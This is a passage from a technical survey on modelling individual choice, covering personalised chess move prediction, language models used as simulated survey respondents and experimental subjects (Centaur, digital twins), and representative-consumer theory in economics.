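| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Maia-2 with the embedding of the player's band | 51.5% |
| Adjusting the embedding to the player's games | 51.9% |
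| Training the network on prototypes first | 52.5% |
| Starting from similar prototypes | 53.2% |

With 500 games, accuracy rises only to 53.7%, so most of the gain comes from the first 20. Adjusting the whole network for the new player, rather than just the embedding, lowers accuracy slightly with 20 games and raises it slightly with 500. Tang and colleagues describe Maia4All as 250 times more data-efficient than fine-tuning, because 20 games give about the same gain as 5,000 did before. The two gains come from different players and different starting models, so the figure is approximate. The test players had also played many more games than the researchers used. People who have played only 20 games may be less consistent or still improving quickly, which would make them harder to predict.

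Personal information has so far added much less for the strongest players. In early attempts, McIlroy-Young's team couldn't reproduce their gains for grandmasters. Carlson (2026), in *Matilda*, added player embeddings to a system based on Maia-3, which improved accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points for players rated 3000 or more. Adding a chess engine's evaluations of the likely moves improved it by six points. Perhaps top players differ less because they more often agree on the best move.

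In *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors*, Sogliuzzo, Rautureau and Piette (2026) fitted embeddings for 16 twentieth-century champions and raised Maia-2's average accuracy only from 45.0% to 45.5%. Their method may be part of the reason, because they didn't first train the network on prototypes, and without that step Maia-2 gained just as little for ordinary players.

### What accuracy leaves out

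All these accuracy figures measure how often the player made the model's most likely move. Like the average probability used to test the electricity forecasts, this measure favors overconfident models. If a player chooses move A 60% of the time and move B 40% of the time in a position, a model that always plays A scores higher than one that varies its moves in the same proportions as the player. But someone who prepared for a match against that player by practicing with the first model would never face B.

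A model that always picks the most likely move can also misrepresent how well people play. Suppose that in every position, each player in a rating band has a 60% chance of finding the right move and a 40% chance of making a mistake. A model that always plays the right move would predict their moves with 60% accuracy, the highest possible, but it would play better than they do because it would never make a mistake.

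Maia and its successors produce a probability for every move, which researchers can test with a measure called perplexity. A perplexity of 4 means that the model gave the moves people actually made an average probability of one in four, using the geometric mean. For the example player who chooses A 60% of the time, a model with the right probabilities has a perplexity of 1.96. A model that is certain of A has an infinite perplexity, because it gives B a probability of zero. With 20 games by a new player, Maia4All lowered perplexity from 4.53 to 4.30, so it improved the probabilities as well as the best guesses.

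Sogliuzzo and colleagues tried a different measure, which compares all of a model's moves with all of a player's moves. They described each move by the board before and after it, and reduced this description to a point on a two-dimensional map. They then divided the map into 225 cells and compared how often the model's and the player's moves fell into each cell. The measure is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. It averaged 0.046 between two sets of games by the same champion, and was at least 0.101 between different champions.

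| Model | Move accuracy | Difference from the player's moves |
|---|---|---|
| Maia-2 | 45.0% | 0.159 |
| With an embedding for the player | 45.5% | 0.141 |
| With the embedding and a short search ahead | 26.3% | 0.101 |

Adding the search made the model much worse at predicting moves but brought its overall mix of moves closer to the player's. Sogliuzzo and colleagues conclude that accuracy alone is a poor measure of style, but they warn that the search and the map may simply have smoothed out differences. A model could also score well on this measure while making the right kinds of moves in the wrong positions. All three versions gave only one move per position, so the experiment doesn't show whether they reproduced how a player's choices vary in the same position.

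*Amadeus* (Hanna, 2026) tested variation more directly by letting models of eight elite players, including Magnus Carlsen and Hikaru Nakamura, play each other. The training data contained none of the real games between these eight. Each of the 28 pairs played 10,000 games, in which the models chose moves at random according to their probabilities, after an adjustment that made poor moves less likely. Hanna compared the simulated games with 1,609 real ones, using a distance that is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for those with no overlap.

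| Model of each player | Distance in results | Distance in openings |
|---|---|---|
| Same general model for everyone | 0.16 | 0.55 |
| Personal embedding instead of a rating | 0.15 | 0.54 |
| Personal adjustment to the five likeliest moves | 0.16 | 0.44 |

Both personal methods had passed the usual test of giving a player's moves a higher probability than the general model or any other player's model did. But one mainly improved the results of the games, and the other improved only the openings. A model can therefore predict someone's moves well and still be wrong about how their games begin or end.

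Even a perfect model would show a distance of more than 0.3 in openings, because there were only 25 to 131 real games per pair. This effect may account for about half of the apparent improvement in openings. Hanna also reassigned the eight personal adjustments among the players in all 40,320 possible ways. The correct assignment matched the real openings best, which is stronger evidence that the models had captured individual players. The results of the games are harder to interpret, because grandmasters often resign or agree to a draw and the simulated players could do neither.

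## Language models that stand in for survey respondents and experimental subjects

Unlike a chess model, which can predict only chess moves, a language model can in principle predict choices in any experiment or survey that researchers can describe in words. Some researchers and companies now use language models in place of people. The best-known model for psychology experiments is Centaur, which Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) introduced in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*.

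### One model for 160 experiments

Binz and colleagues rewrote the data from 160 experiments as plain text, including the instructions, what each participant saw and what they chose. The collection, called Psych-101, contains 10.7 million choices by 60,092 people in tasks on gambling, memory, learning and other topics. They then fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B, an open language model from Meta, to predict the choices. This increased the number of parameters by 0.15% and took about five days on one processor.

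Centaur was trained on data from 90% of the participants in each Psych-101 experiment and tested on the other 10%. It was also tested on experiments that were not in Psych-101. The table shows the average probability (the geometric mean) that each model gave to the choices people actually made. The specialised models are psychologists' models of each task, such as versions of prospect theory.

| Test | Centaur | Llama without fine-tuning | Specialised model |
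|---|---|---|---|
| New participants, familiar experiments | 64% | 56% | 57% |
| Familiar task with a new cover story | 60% | 53% | 54% |
| Choice between three slot machines instead of two | 66% | 54% | 38% |
| Logical reasoning | 19% | 15% | None |

Centaur beat the specialised models in all but one of the familiar experiments for which the researchers had such a model. The specialised model transferred badly to the third slot machine, judged against the 33% that random guessing would have given.

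### Adapting to a person without personal parameters

Centaur uses the same parameters for everyone, so it is a pooled model. But before each prediction, it receives the participant's earlier choices in the experiment and any feedback on them, which can reveal what kind of person is choosing. Suppose 60% of people choose A. If each person always chooses the same option, someone who chose A before is certain to choose it again, but if everyone chooses A with probability 0.6, the earlier choice doesn't help predict the next one. A model trained on many people's series of choices can learn which of these patterns a task tends to produce.

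The best possible prediction of a person's next choice averages over the tastes of people who have made the same earlier choices, which is how Revelt and Train made predictions for electricity customers. Training a network to predict the next choice pushes its predictions towards the same average, without anyone having to specify a distribution of tastes. Centaur can therefore adapt to a person without a separate set of parameters, whereas the personal chess models needed one for each player. At the start of an experiment, though, Centaur has only the instructions, so it has to make the same prediction for everyone.

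This ability may explain part of Centaur's lead. Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, point out that psychologists usually fit a specialised model to each participant and then test it on that participant's remaining choices. Testing on new participants rules this out, so the specialised models, like Centaur, had no personal parameters, and they were less able to compensate for the lack. Psych-101 also neglects data on individual differences, as Binz and colleagues acknowledge in their preprint, *Centaur* (2024).

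### Predicting one choice or producing a whole series

Predicting a person's next choice is easier than simulating a person. Suppose someone chooses between two slot machines 100 times and switches once, after the better machine becomes the worse one. A model that always predicts a repeat of the last choice will be right about 98 of the 99 choices after the first. But if the same model generated the choices itself, it would never switch machines.

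Binz and colleagues let Centaur play by itself, feeding its own choices back into its input. In a task with two slot machines, it averaged 54.1 points, close to the human average of 52.8, and explored the less familiar machine about as much as people did. In another task, some people repeat choices that have paid off, while others work out where each choice leads. Centaur's simulated players included both kinds and mixtures of the two, so it did more than reproduce an average participant.

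Namazova and colleagues ran similar simulations and got worse results. In the two-machine task, people explore more when they have six choices left than when they have one. Centaur predicted people's choices well but did not show this effect when it made the choices itself. The two teams measured different things, so both results may be right, but a good simulator should pass both tests.

In a task where the better machine changes halfway through, some of Centaur's simulated players never switched. The original Llama model behaved more like the benchmark, even though Centaur was better at predicting single choices. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the benchmark came from a simple learning model and not from people. Centaur may rely too much on the player's last choice, which is less informative in simulations because the earlier choices are Centaur's own. In the third task,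 a card-sorting test that Centaur had not seen in training, it made many more errors than people did and predicted their choices less well than a specialised model.

Other critics doubt that good predictions show much about the mind. *Centaur: A model without a theory* argues that the researchers did not test Centaur severely, that it behaves implausibly when given absurd instructions, and that predicting behavior successfully is not the same as explaining it. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) suggests that regularities in the Psych-101 data may account for some of Centaur's success.

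Binz addressed some of these doubts in public comments when the paper came out. In one experiment, people had predicted human players of economic games more easily than artificial ones, and Centaur was also more accurate for human players (64%) than for artificial ones (35%). Binz told The New York Times in July 2025 that this meant Centaur had picked up something important about human cognition. The result shows a human-like pattern of errors, but it doesn't show that the errors have the same cause. Whalen's *Groundbreaking New AI Trained on Psychology Studies Can Predict Human Behavior* also quotes Binz as saying that Centaur "needs to be externally validated by the research community".

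Later work supports a more limited use for Centaur. *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science* (2026) had AI agents based on Gemini 3.1 Pro design experiments and develop theories of choice, with 25 simulated Centaur participants in each experiment. It found that these theories can also describe real people's choices in experiments the agents had not used, though the test compared only the shares of people choosing each option in a pair, not individuals' choices. Fine-tuning may also be unnecessary for good predictions. According to *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026), GeCCo, a system in which a language model writes conventional cognitive models as code, performed as well as or better than Centaur. Psychologists can read that code, which partly answers the complaint about explanation.

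### Simulating people from interviews

Centaur's participants are anonymous, but other researchers simulate particular people and compare the simulated answers with the real ones. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) did this in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, which they revised in 2026 using Claude Opus 5.5. An AI interviewer spent about two hours talking to each of 1,052 American adults about their lives and opinions. The participants then answered the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, and a personality questionnaire. They also played five economic games for real money and took part in five experiments. Two weeks later, they repeated everything except the interview.

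Park and colleagues simulated a person by putting information about that person into Claude's prompt and asking Claude to answer as the person would. They left out the answers Claude had to predict and removed 27 survey questions that overlapped with the interview.

| Prediction based on | Correct survey answers | As a percentage of retest agreement | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most common answer to each question | 59.3% | 75% | 0% |
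| Demographics | 60.4% | 76% | 5% |
| Interview | 69.4% | 87% | 50% |
| Other survey answers | 69.3% | 87% | 50% |
| Interview and other survey answers | 72.8% | 92% | 67% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% | 100% |

Researchers often divide a model's accuracy by retest agreement, because nobody can expect a model to predict answers that people don't repeat. An earlier version of this work reported 85% for the interviews. But giving everyone the most common answer already achieves 75%, without any information about individuals. The last column instead shows how much of the gap between that baseline and retest agreement a model closes. Demographics close almost none of it, while the interview and survey answers together close two thirds.

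A model's accuracy can also exceed retest agreement. Someone who answers yes with probability 0.8 gives the same answer twice only 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²), but a model that always predicts yes is right 80% of the time. If all the survey questions had two possible answers, retest agreement of 79.5% would mean that the highest possible accuracy was between 79.5% and 88%. The lower figure applies if some people always repeat their answers and others answer at random, and the higher one if everyone is equally inconsistent. This assumes that people answer afresh each time. If they remember their earlier answers, they will look more consistent than they are.

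The results for personality depend on the measure. With demographics alone, the correlation between simulated and real traits was 0.73, but the average error was 0.65 points on a five-point scale, the same as from giving everyone the average score on each trait. Even an average profile can correlate highly with most people's profiles if most people score higher on the same traits. With the interview and survey answers, the correlation rose to 0.86 and the error fell to 0.47, compared with 0.95 and 0.30 when people retook the test.

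In the economic games, the extra information did not help. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average error was 0.27 when the model was given only demographics and 0.29 when it was given all the information. Predicting the average choice in each game for everyone gave an error of 0.28. When people played the games again, their choices differed from their original ones by 0.21. An open model, Qwen3.5-27B, did better after the researchers fine-tuned it on other participants' interviews, surveys and choices. Its error was 0.24, but it achieved this by giving nearly everyone the same answer.

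The simulations also got group averages wrong. The typical error in a survey question's average answer was 0.31 standard deviations when the simulations were given demographics and 0.16 when they were given the interview and survey answers. Three of the researchers cofounded Simile, a company that develops simulations of this kind, after they had designed the study and collected the data.

### Digital twins on unfamiliar questions

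Park and colleagues have not released their interviews, but other researchers can build simulated people, or digital twins, from a public data set, *Twin-2K-500* (Toubia and colleagues, 2025). Its 2,058 American participants spent an average of 2.4 hours answering about 500 questions on their personality, abilities, economic preferences and other matters. In a first test, the twins' answers had an accuracy of 0.72, where a perfect match scores 1 and a miss by half the length of the answer scale scores 0.5. This was 88% of participants' own accuracy in matching their earlier answers when asked again, which implies a retest accuracy of about 0.82.

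Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) ran a larger test in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*. They invited the same people to 19 new studies, on topics from hiring algorithms to sharing misinformation, and 1,784 took part. The twins, based on GPT-4.1, answered the same questions. The table shows the twins' accuracy and the average correlation between the answers of people and their twins.

| What the model knew about the person | Accuracy | Correlation |
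|---|---|---|
| Random answers, without a model | 0.629 | 0.00 |
| Nothing | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| Answers to over 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.20 |

If people were as consistent in the new studies as in the old ones, the full twins would reach 91% of retest accuracy, the model given no information about individuals would reach 90%, and random answers would reach 77%. The personal data mainly helped rank people. Suppose two people with similar demographics rate their lack of control over their lives at 2 and 4 on a seven-point scale. If adding personal data changes their twins' answers from 3 and 3 to 3 and 5, the twins are now in the right order, but each is still off by one point.

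The average across all twins was also a poor estimate of the human average, differing from it by 0.35 standard deviations on a typical question. Peng and colleagues calculate that asking about ten people would have given an equally good estimate.

Some of the twins' errors were systematic. Their answers showed more knowledge, more trust in other people, and more acceptance of algorithms in hiring than their human counterparts' answers did. Their choices between products did not show the attraction and compromise effects. They strongly tended to stay with the default option in a well-known experiment, but not in a newly designed one. The model's training data probably included descriptions of the well-known experiment, so a twin's success in reproducing a famous result is weak evidence that it will predict a new one.

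Using GPT-5, DeepSeek or Gemini 3 Pro instead did not improve the results overall, and using Centaur made them worse. All of these models are older than the one in Park and colleagues' revised study, which may partly explain that study's better results. The questions probably also contributed, because Park and colleagues used answers to some survey questions to predict answers to others in the same survey, while the mega-study asked about new topics. Personal information did not help Park and colleagues either when they turned from opinions to economic games.

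### Why simulated answers vary too little

In 154 of the mega-study's 164 comparisons, the twins' answers varied less than people's. Some loss of variation is unavoidable if a model gives its best guess for each person. As *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) notes, no set of information fully captures a person. Suppose that a description explains 20% of the variance in people's answers. The best guess m then has a variance of

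$$\mathrm{Var}(m) = 0.2\,\mathrm{Var}(y),$$

where y is the real answer, so the standard deviation of the guesses is √0.2, or about 45%, of the true one. The same thing happened to the partially pooled estimates of households' tastes, which varied less than the tastes themselves.

A model could instead draw each answer at random from the answers of people with the same description. This restores the full spread but makes the answers less accurate for each person. A best guess has an error variance of 0.8. A random draw adds a second, unrelated deviation of the same size, which raises the error variance to 1.6. The table gives all figures in units of the true standard deviation.

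| Answer given for each person | Spread of answers | Correlation with the real answers | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| The population average | 0 | None | 1.00 |
| The best guess from the description | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.89 |
| A random draw given the description | 1.00 | 0.20 | 1.26 |

Random draws predict individuals' answers less accurately than giving everyone the population average, although they reproduce the population's distribution of answers perfectly. Researchers should therefore prefer random draws for studying how opinions are distributed and the best guess for predicting a particular person's answer.

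The mega-study's twins had an average correlation of 0.20 with their human counterparts. Random draws from the correct distribution of answers for each description would do equally well if the descriptions explained 20% of the variance. But the twins' answers varied too little to be such draws, and removing most of the randomness from GPT-4.1's answers raised the correlation only to 0.23. If these less random answers were the best possible guesses, the personal data would explain only about 5% of the variance. It seems more likely that GPT-4.1 used the data badly than that 500 answers contain so little information about a person.

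Peng and colleagues give another reason for thinking that the twins are not individual enough. On a scale from 0 to 1, the twins' answers differed by 0.175 from those of the model that knew nothing about the person, and by 0.252 from the person's own. But ideal best guesses would show the same pattern in the example above, where they are typically 0.45 from the population average and 0.89 from the person. A best guess is closer to the person than to the average only if the description explains more than half of the variance. Park and colleagues' simulations were closer to the person when they used the interview and survey answers, matching the person's real answer 73% of the time and a generic simulation's answer 64% of the time.

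Better information also restored some of the lost variation. The standard deviation of Claude's simulated survey answers was 70% of the real one when the model was given demographics, and 87% when it was given the interview and survey answers. The older GPT-4o lost little variation even with demographics, so the problem does not simply disappear as models improve.

Researchers usually measure an experiment's effect relative to the spread of people's answers, so simulated answers that vary too little make the effect look larger. In Park and colleagues' five experiments, simulations based on demographics exaggerated effects by a median factor of 8.2, and those based on interviews and surveys by 4.9. Simulated answers with 70% of the real spread would by themselves exaggerate an effect only 1.4 times, so the model must also have overestimated how strongly people react. The number of participants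 an experiment needs is inversely proportional to the square of the effect, so a researcher who relied on an effect 4.9 times too large would recruit only about one twenty-fourth of the people needed.

### Groups whose members are too alike

Most simulations use only demographics, so it matters how well models represent differences within and between groups. In *Large language models that replace human participants*, Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2025) compared four language models with 3,200 people from 16 demographic groups. They found that the models misrepresented groups and portrayed their members as too alike. They attribute this to how developers train language models, so they expect newer models to have the same problems. Training on many people's pooled preferences may contribute to the uniformity.

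A model that gives the most likely answer for every member of a group can exaggerate or erase differences between groups. Suppose that 40% of one group and 60% of another support a policy. The model answers no for everyone in the first group and yes for everyone in the second, so a difference of 20 percentage points becomes one of 100. If the real figures are 60% and 80%, every simulated person says yes and the difference disappears. In both cases, the simulated answers also lose all disagreement within each group.

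In *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?*, Smith and colleagues at the Pew Research Center (2026) report that digital twins estimated public opinion poorly, with especially large errors for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults. *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*, a chapter of the same study, adds that the twins tended to exaggerate differences between groups and to give nearly unanimous answers to some questions.

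In December 2026, Ratto's *When LLMs Speak for Groups* compared three leading language models with ten surveys from the United States and Canada. Depending on the topic, the models understated or overstated the differences between groups, and they rarely identified which groups differed most. Using a survey's average answer for every group was more accurate than using the models' answers for each group. The models' errors were larger for people with less education, lower incomes or no work, and for racial and ethnic minorities.

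This comparison is demanding because the survey average comes from the real answers, which a researcher who wants to replace a survey would not have. But many researchers already have a national result and want to know how groups differ from it. For them, these models would have given worse estimates than the national result alone.

Training a model on survey data can help it simulate respondents. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) describes one such model, which is small enough to run on a laptop. On unseen questions from the surveys used in training, about 4.5% of a group's simulated answers would have to change to match the real distribution. Using the national figures for every group gave an error of 5.6%, and a conventional statistical model gave 5.1%. The model also got the direction of group differences right in 84% of cases, compared with 77% for the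 statistical model. On entirely new questions, however, its error was 4.7%, compared with 3.7% and 3.3% for two larger commercial models, so a model trained on surveys doesn't always beat a more capable general one.

Another remedy is to ask the model for the probability of each answer instead of a single answer. In the example with 40% and 60% support, averaging accurate probabilities would give the right share for each group without the noise of random draws. A researcher could still use the most likely answer to predict an individual's response. The remedy works only if the probabilities are accurate for each group, which Ratto's results give reason to doubt.

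More information about each person can also reduce gaps in accuracy between groups. With demographics alone, the accuracy of Park and colleagues' simulations differed by up to 6.9 percentage points between education levels. Adding the interview and survey answers reduced this to 2.7 points. When people answered the same questions again, their consistency differed by 3.5 points between the same groups, so a model can be less accurate for some groups partly because their members change their answers more often. The gap between political groups fell from 7.9 points to 5.2, the same as their gap in retest consistency, but the gap by religious attendance grew from 2.7 to 3.9.

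## The representative consumer in economics

Economists who study whole economies have often replaced millions of consumers with a representative agent, a single imagined consumer who chooses what the whole population buys and saves, whereas researchers who build simulated respondents hope to preserve the differences between people. In *Retrospectives*, Hartley (1996) traces the idea of a representative agent to the representative firm, which Alfred Marshall invented to describe an industry whose firms differ. Critics drove it out of economics, partly because it ignored important differences, but it later returned.

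Kirman (1992), in *Whom or What Does the Representative Individual Represent?*, explains why the representative consumer appealed to economists. They wanted to base theories of the whole economy on a theory of individual choice, in which people choose the best option they can afford. They also wanted the economy to have a single, stable equilibrium, meaning one set of prices at which supply equals demand, because otherwise they couldn't say what a new tax would change. A model with one textbook consumer meets both goals.

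Economists can make two different claims when they use a representative consumer. The positive claim is that this consumer would buy exactly what the population buys in total, whatever the prices and total income. The normative claim, which can be false even when the positive claim is true, is that this consumer's welfare measures the population's.

### When the distribution of income doesn't matter

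If total demand is the demand of one consumer, it can depend only on prices and total income, so moving money from one person to another must leave it unchanged. William Gorman showed in 1953 that this holds exactly when, at any given prices, everyone spends an extra unit of income in the same way, however rich they are.

The table shows what two people, Ana and Ben, spend on food before and after Ana gives Ben 50.

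| Spending on food | Incomes 100 and 100 | Incomes 50 and 150 |
|---|---|---|
| Condition holds: Ana spends 20 plus 30% of her income, Ben 5 plus 30% of his | 50 + 35 = 85 | 35 + 50 = 85 |
| Condition fails: Ana spends 30% of her income, Ben 60% of his | 30 + 60 = 90 | 15 + 90 = 105 |

In the first row, Ana and Ben have different tastes, but their total spending on food stays the same because Ana cuts hers by 15 and Ben raises his by 15. In the second row, the total changes even though prices and total income do not, so no single consumer could have produced both totals.

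Economists can relax the condition by assuming that everyone's share of total income stays fixed. If Ana and Ben each always get half of their joint income, and their percentages in the second row don't depend on the price of food, together they spend 45% of that income on food, as one person might. Sandomirskiy and Ushchev (2024) study the general case in *The geometry of consumer preference aggregation*. With fixed incomes, a representative consumer always exists if everyone has homothetic preferences, meaning that the proportions in which people buy goods depend on prices but not on income.

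But this consumer represents the population only for one distribution of income. After Ana's gift, someone who spends 45% of their income on food would still spend 90, while Ana and Ben spend 105. Kirman considers this a serious problem because many policies are intended to affect some people more than others. In one model he uses as an example, new limits on borrowing to buy shares affect only some investors, and the consumer who represented the investors before the change no longer does.

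Even if incomes stay fixed, the representative consumer's gain can differ from the total gain of the people it represents. Suppose the price of food halves. We can measure each person's gain by the pay rise that would have been equally good at the old prices. Ana's and Ben's gains are 23.1 and 51.6, or 74.7 together, while the representative consumer's is 73.2. The gap is larger if Ana spends everything on food and Ben spends nothing on it. Their total gain is then 100, all of it Ana's, but a representative consumer who spends half of the joint income on food gains 83.

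The price cut is equivalent to multiplying Ana's income by 2 and Ben's by 1. For the representative consumer, it is equivalent to multiplying income by the geometric mean of these numbers, 1.41, which is lower than their ordinary average of 1.5. Sandomirskiy and Ushchev prove that, for homothetic preferences, using a representative consumer always produces the lowest estimate of welfare gains compatible with total demand. They suggest that this may help explain why recent studies have found surprisingly small gains from international trade.

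Data on how much purchases vary between people can reveal whether the normative claim holds. Maes and Malhotra (2024), in *Beyond the Mean*, start from the fact that the welfare effect of a price change depends on how much each person buys, multiplied by how strongly that person's purchases respond to income. A representative consumer multiplies the two averages instead of averaging the products. For a single good, the difference is

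$$E\!\left[q\,\frac{\partial q}{\partial y}\right] - E[q]\,E\!\left[\frac{\partial q}{\partial y}\right] = \frac{1}{2}\,\frac{\partial\,\mathrm{Var}(q)}{\partial y},$$

where q is the quantity a person buys, y is income, and the averages are over people with the same income. The normative claim therefore requires that the variance of purchases not change with income. In the first row of the table, Ana and Ben differ by 15 at any equal incomes, so they pass this test. In the second row, they differ by 30 if both have 100 and by 60 if both have 200, so they fail it. The test needs data on people with different incomes, and it assumes that rich and poor people have the same mix of tastes.

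### Total demand can take almost any form

Without such restrictions, there may be no representative consumer even in the positive sense. In this example, Ana and Ben each have 10 to spend on tea and coffee:

| | Tea costs 2, coffee costs 1 | Tea costs 1, coffee costs 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Ana buys | 5 tea | 4 tea, 3 coffee |
| Ben buys | 3 tea, 4 coffee | 5 coffee |
| Together | 8 tea, 4 coffee | 4 tea, 8 coffee |

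Ana's choices are consistent. She prefers 4 tea and 3 coffee to 5 tea, but at the first prices she spent 10 on 5 tea, and the combination she prefers would have cost 11. Ben's choices are consistent for the same reason, with tea and coffee swapped. Together, however, they spend 20 on 8 tea and 4 coffee at the first prices, when 4 tea and 8 coffee would have cost 16. At the second prices, they spend 20 on 4 tea and 8 coffee, when 8 tea and 4 coffee would have cost 16. A single consumer who made both choices would be contradicting themselves.

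In the early 1970s, Hugo Sonnenschein, Rolf Mantel and Gerard Debreu proved how little structure total demand must have. They considered an economy in which people own goods and trade them, and studied excess demand, the amount people want to buy minus the amount they own. Consistent choice by individuals guarantees only three properties of the total:

- It changes continuously with prices.
- Its total value is zero, because people can spend only what they earn by selling.
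- It depends only on relative prices, so doubling every price changes nothing.

For any function with these three properties, there is a group of ordinary, consistent consumers whose excess demand matches it at all prices above some minimum, however small. The economy may therefore have many equilibria, some of them unstable.

Choice shares are more constrained than total demand. If each person chooses consistently, the shares must at least satisfy regularity and the triangle inequalities. Total demand is less constrained mainly because prices also affect incomes. If tea becomes more expensive, people who own tea become richer, and how they use the extra money can push total demand in almost any direction.

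Making people more alike doesn't solve the problem. Kirman and Karl-Josef Koch showed in 1986 that the result still holds if everyone has the same preferences and almost the same income. But Kirman cites work by Werner Hildenbrand and Jean-Michel Grandmont in which a wide enough spread of incomes or preferences makes total demand well behaved. In Grandmont's example, people don't need to choose consistently, as long as they stay within their budgets. So well-behaved total demand is weak evidence that individuals are consistent.

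These results also depend on seeing only total purchases. Maes and Malhotra show that the mean and variance of purchases together can reveal inconsistent choices. In a simulated population, a test based on the first three moments detected inconsistency when more than about 40–50% of people chose inconsistently.

### A representative who disagrees with everyone

Kirman's most striking objection applies even when the positive claim is true. A representative consumer may prefer situation A to situation B although every real person prefers B to A. Michael Jerison constructed the first numerical example in 1984. His *Nonrepresentative Representative Consumers* (1997) gives a more extreme one, which works as follows.

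1. Ana and Ben each have an income of 100, and both goods cost 1. The price of good 1 then doubles. Each of them would need an income of 175 to be as well off as before.
2. They need the extra money at slightly different stages. After the first 10% of the price rise, Ana needs 108.0 and Ben 107.5.
3. Both spend most of their money on good 1 as long as they are at least as well off as they were at the start. If they fall even slightly below that level, they quickly switch to good 2.
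4. An economist calculates the representative consumer's compensation from average purchases. If the average person buys 78 units and the price rises by 0.01, they need another 0.78 to keep buying the same amount. The economist adds this to both incomes, works out what Ana and Ben would buy next, and repeats the calculation until the price has doubled.
5. The average payment is slightly too small for Ana, so she begins to buy less of good 1. This lowers average purchases and therefore the next payment, which soon leaves Ben short as well. By the time the price has risen by about 20%, both have almost stopped buying good 1, and further increases seem to cost them almost nothing. The calculation ends with an income of only 112.
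6. Now suppose that the price doubles and both people get an income of 140. Ana and Ben are worse off, because they needed 175. The representative consumer is better off, because 112 would have been enough.

The same calculation would be correct for either person alone, because payments based on that person's own purchases would keep them exactly as well off as at the start. The error comes from paying both people the average. Ana and Ben's total demand satisfies all the conditions for the demand of one consistent consumer, so an economist who saw only the totals would have no reason to suspect a problem.

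The preferences in this example are strange, and Jerison finds that large reversals are unlikely in typical applications. In the 1984 example, a payment of less than 0.5% of total income would have made the representative consumer agree with everyone else. If the representative consumer always divides spending equally between two goods, and the price of one doubles, the compensation calculated for that consumer is within about 6% of what the real consumers need. Jerison also checked Robert Lucas's famous calculation that a representative consumer would give up 42% of initial consumption to raise consumption growth from 3% to 6%. The largest error Jerison could construct for growth changes of this size was less than 3.4%.

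These limits apply when everyone agrees about which situation is better. If Ana gains and Ben loses, economists who use the representative consumer's preference to judge the change do so without anyone having decided whether Ana's gain matters more than Ben's loss. Jerison (2023), in *Social welfare and the unrepresentative representative consumer*, notes one case in which this would be justified. If a planner redistributed income to maximize social welfare, by the planner's own standard, at all prices, the representative consumer would have the planner's preferences. Real governments don't redistribute income like this, so economists can't assume that total demand reflects anyone's view of what is fair.

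Kirman's last objection is that a model with one consumer is a poor test of a theory of individual choice. If the model fits the data badly, the theory may be wrong, or the population may not behave like one person. For example, total consumption in the United States varies less than one standard theory predicts for a single long-lived consumer. Kirman cites a model in which people of different ages each follow that theory, and their total consumption varies as little as the real figures.

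*Can a Representative-Agent Model Represent a Heterogeneous-Agent Economy?* (An, Chang and Kim, 2008) shows the same problem in a simulated economy where households have limited access to credit and insurance and can't freely vary their working hours. An economist could explain this economy's totals as one household's choices only by giving that household preferences that change over time or lack the usual diminishing returns. Economists often get equally odd results from real American data.

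### One consumer who likes variety

The logit formula has its own representative consumer. Anderson, de Palma and Thisse (1988), in *A Representative Consumer Theory of the Logit Model*, derive it without any randomness. Imagine one consumer who divides their purchases between several options, with a fraction s_j going to option j, and whose utility is

$$U = \sum_j s_j V_j - \sum_j s_j \ln s_j.$$

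The first term is larger when the consumer spends more on options with a high value V. The second, called entropy, is largest when purchases are spread evenly, so it represents a taste for variety. At the best division, moving a little spending from one option to another can't raise utility, so V_j − ln s_j must be the same for every option. This makes s_j proportional to e^(V_j), as in the logit formula.

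With a value of 0.45 for A and 0 for B, this consumer buys A 61% of the time. That is also A's share in the earlier population with utility differences of +3 and −1. A 61% share can therefore come from one person who likes variety or from two groups who disagree and mostly stick to their favourites. Observing repeated choices by the same people would distinguish these two cases, but it would not distinguish a person who likes variety from one whose tastes vary at random from day to day.

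A planner who withdraws B needs to know which description is right, because the predicted loss differs. The variety-seeker's utility falls from 0.94 to 0.45, a loss of 0.49, the same as in the pooled logit model with passing tastes. In the divided population, the average loss is 0.68.

*Discrete-Choice Models and Representative Consumer Theory* extends this approach to a broad class of random utility models and finds that the representative consumer in these models always gives the right welfare measure for the modeled population. A single consumer could therefore also give the correct loss of 0.68. But the economist would have to construct that consumer's utility from the two groups' tastes, and can't infer those tastes from the 61% share.

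### When average wealth is enough

The best defence of the representative consumer is that differences between people may hardly affect some totals. In 1998, Per Krusell and Anthony Smith tested this with a model economy of many households that can't fully insure against losing income. Lucky households become richer than unlucky ones, and changes in productivity affect everyone. To decide how much to save, a household has to forecast wages and interest rates, which in principle depend on how much wealth every other household has.

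In Krusell and Smith's model, households forecast capital using only average wealth. They use one rule for good times and another for bad times, each making the logarithm of next period's capital a linear function of the logarithm of current average capital. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) notes that this approach explains more than 99.99% of the variation in capital. Economists call this result approximate aggregation.

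Preston and Roca (2006) explain that it works because a household's saving in this model is almost a linear function of its capital, so rich and poor households save nearly the same fraction of an extra unit of wealth. Gorman's condition therefore nearly holds for saving, and moving wealth between most households hardly changes total saving. The households that behave differently are mainly very poor and own too little capital to affect the total much.

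A fit of 99.99% is less impressive than it sounds because an economy's capital changes slowly. If capital in successive periods has a correlation of 0.99, current capital alone explains 98% of the variation in next period's capital. When *Structural Reinforcement Learning for Heterogeneous Agent Macroeconomics* (2025) solved the same model with a newer method, the distribution of wealth noticeably affected how the economy responded to shocks.

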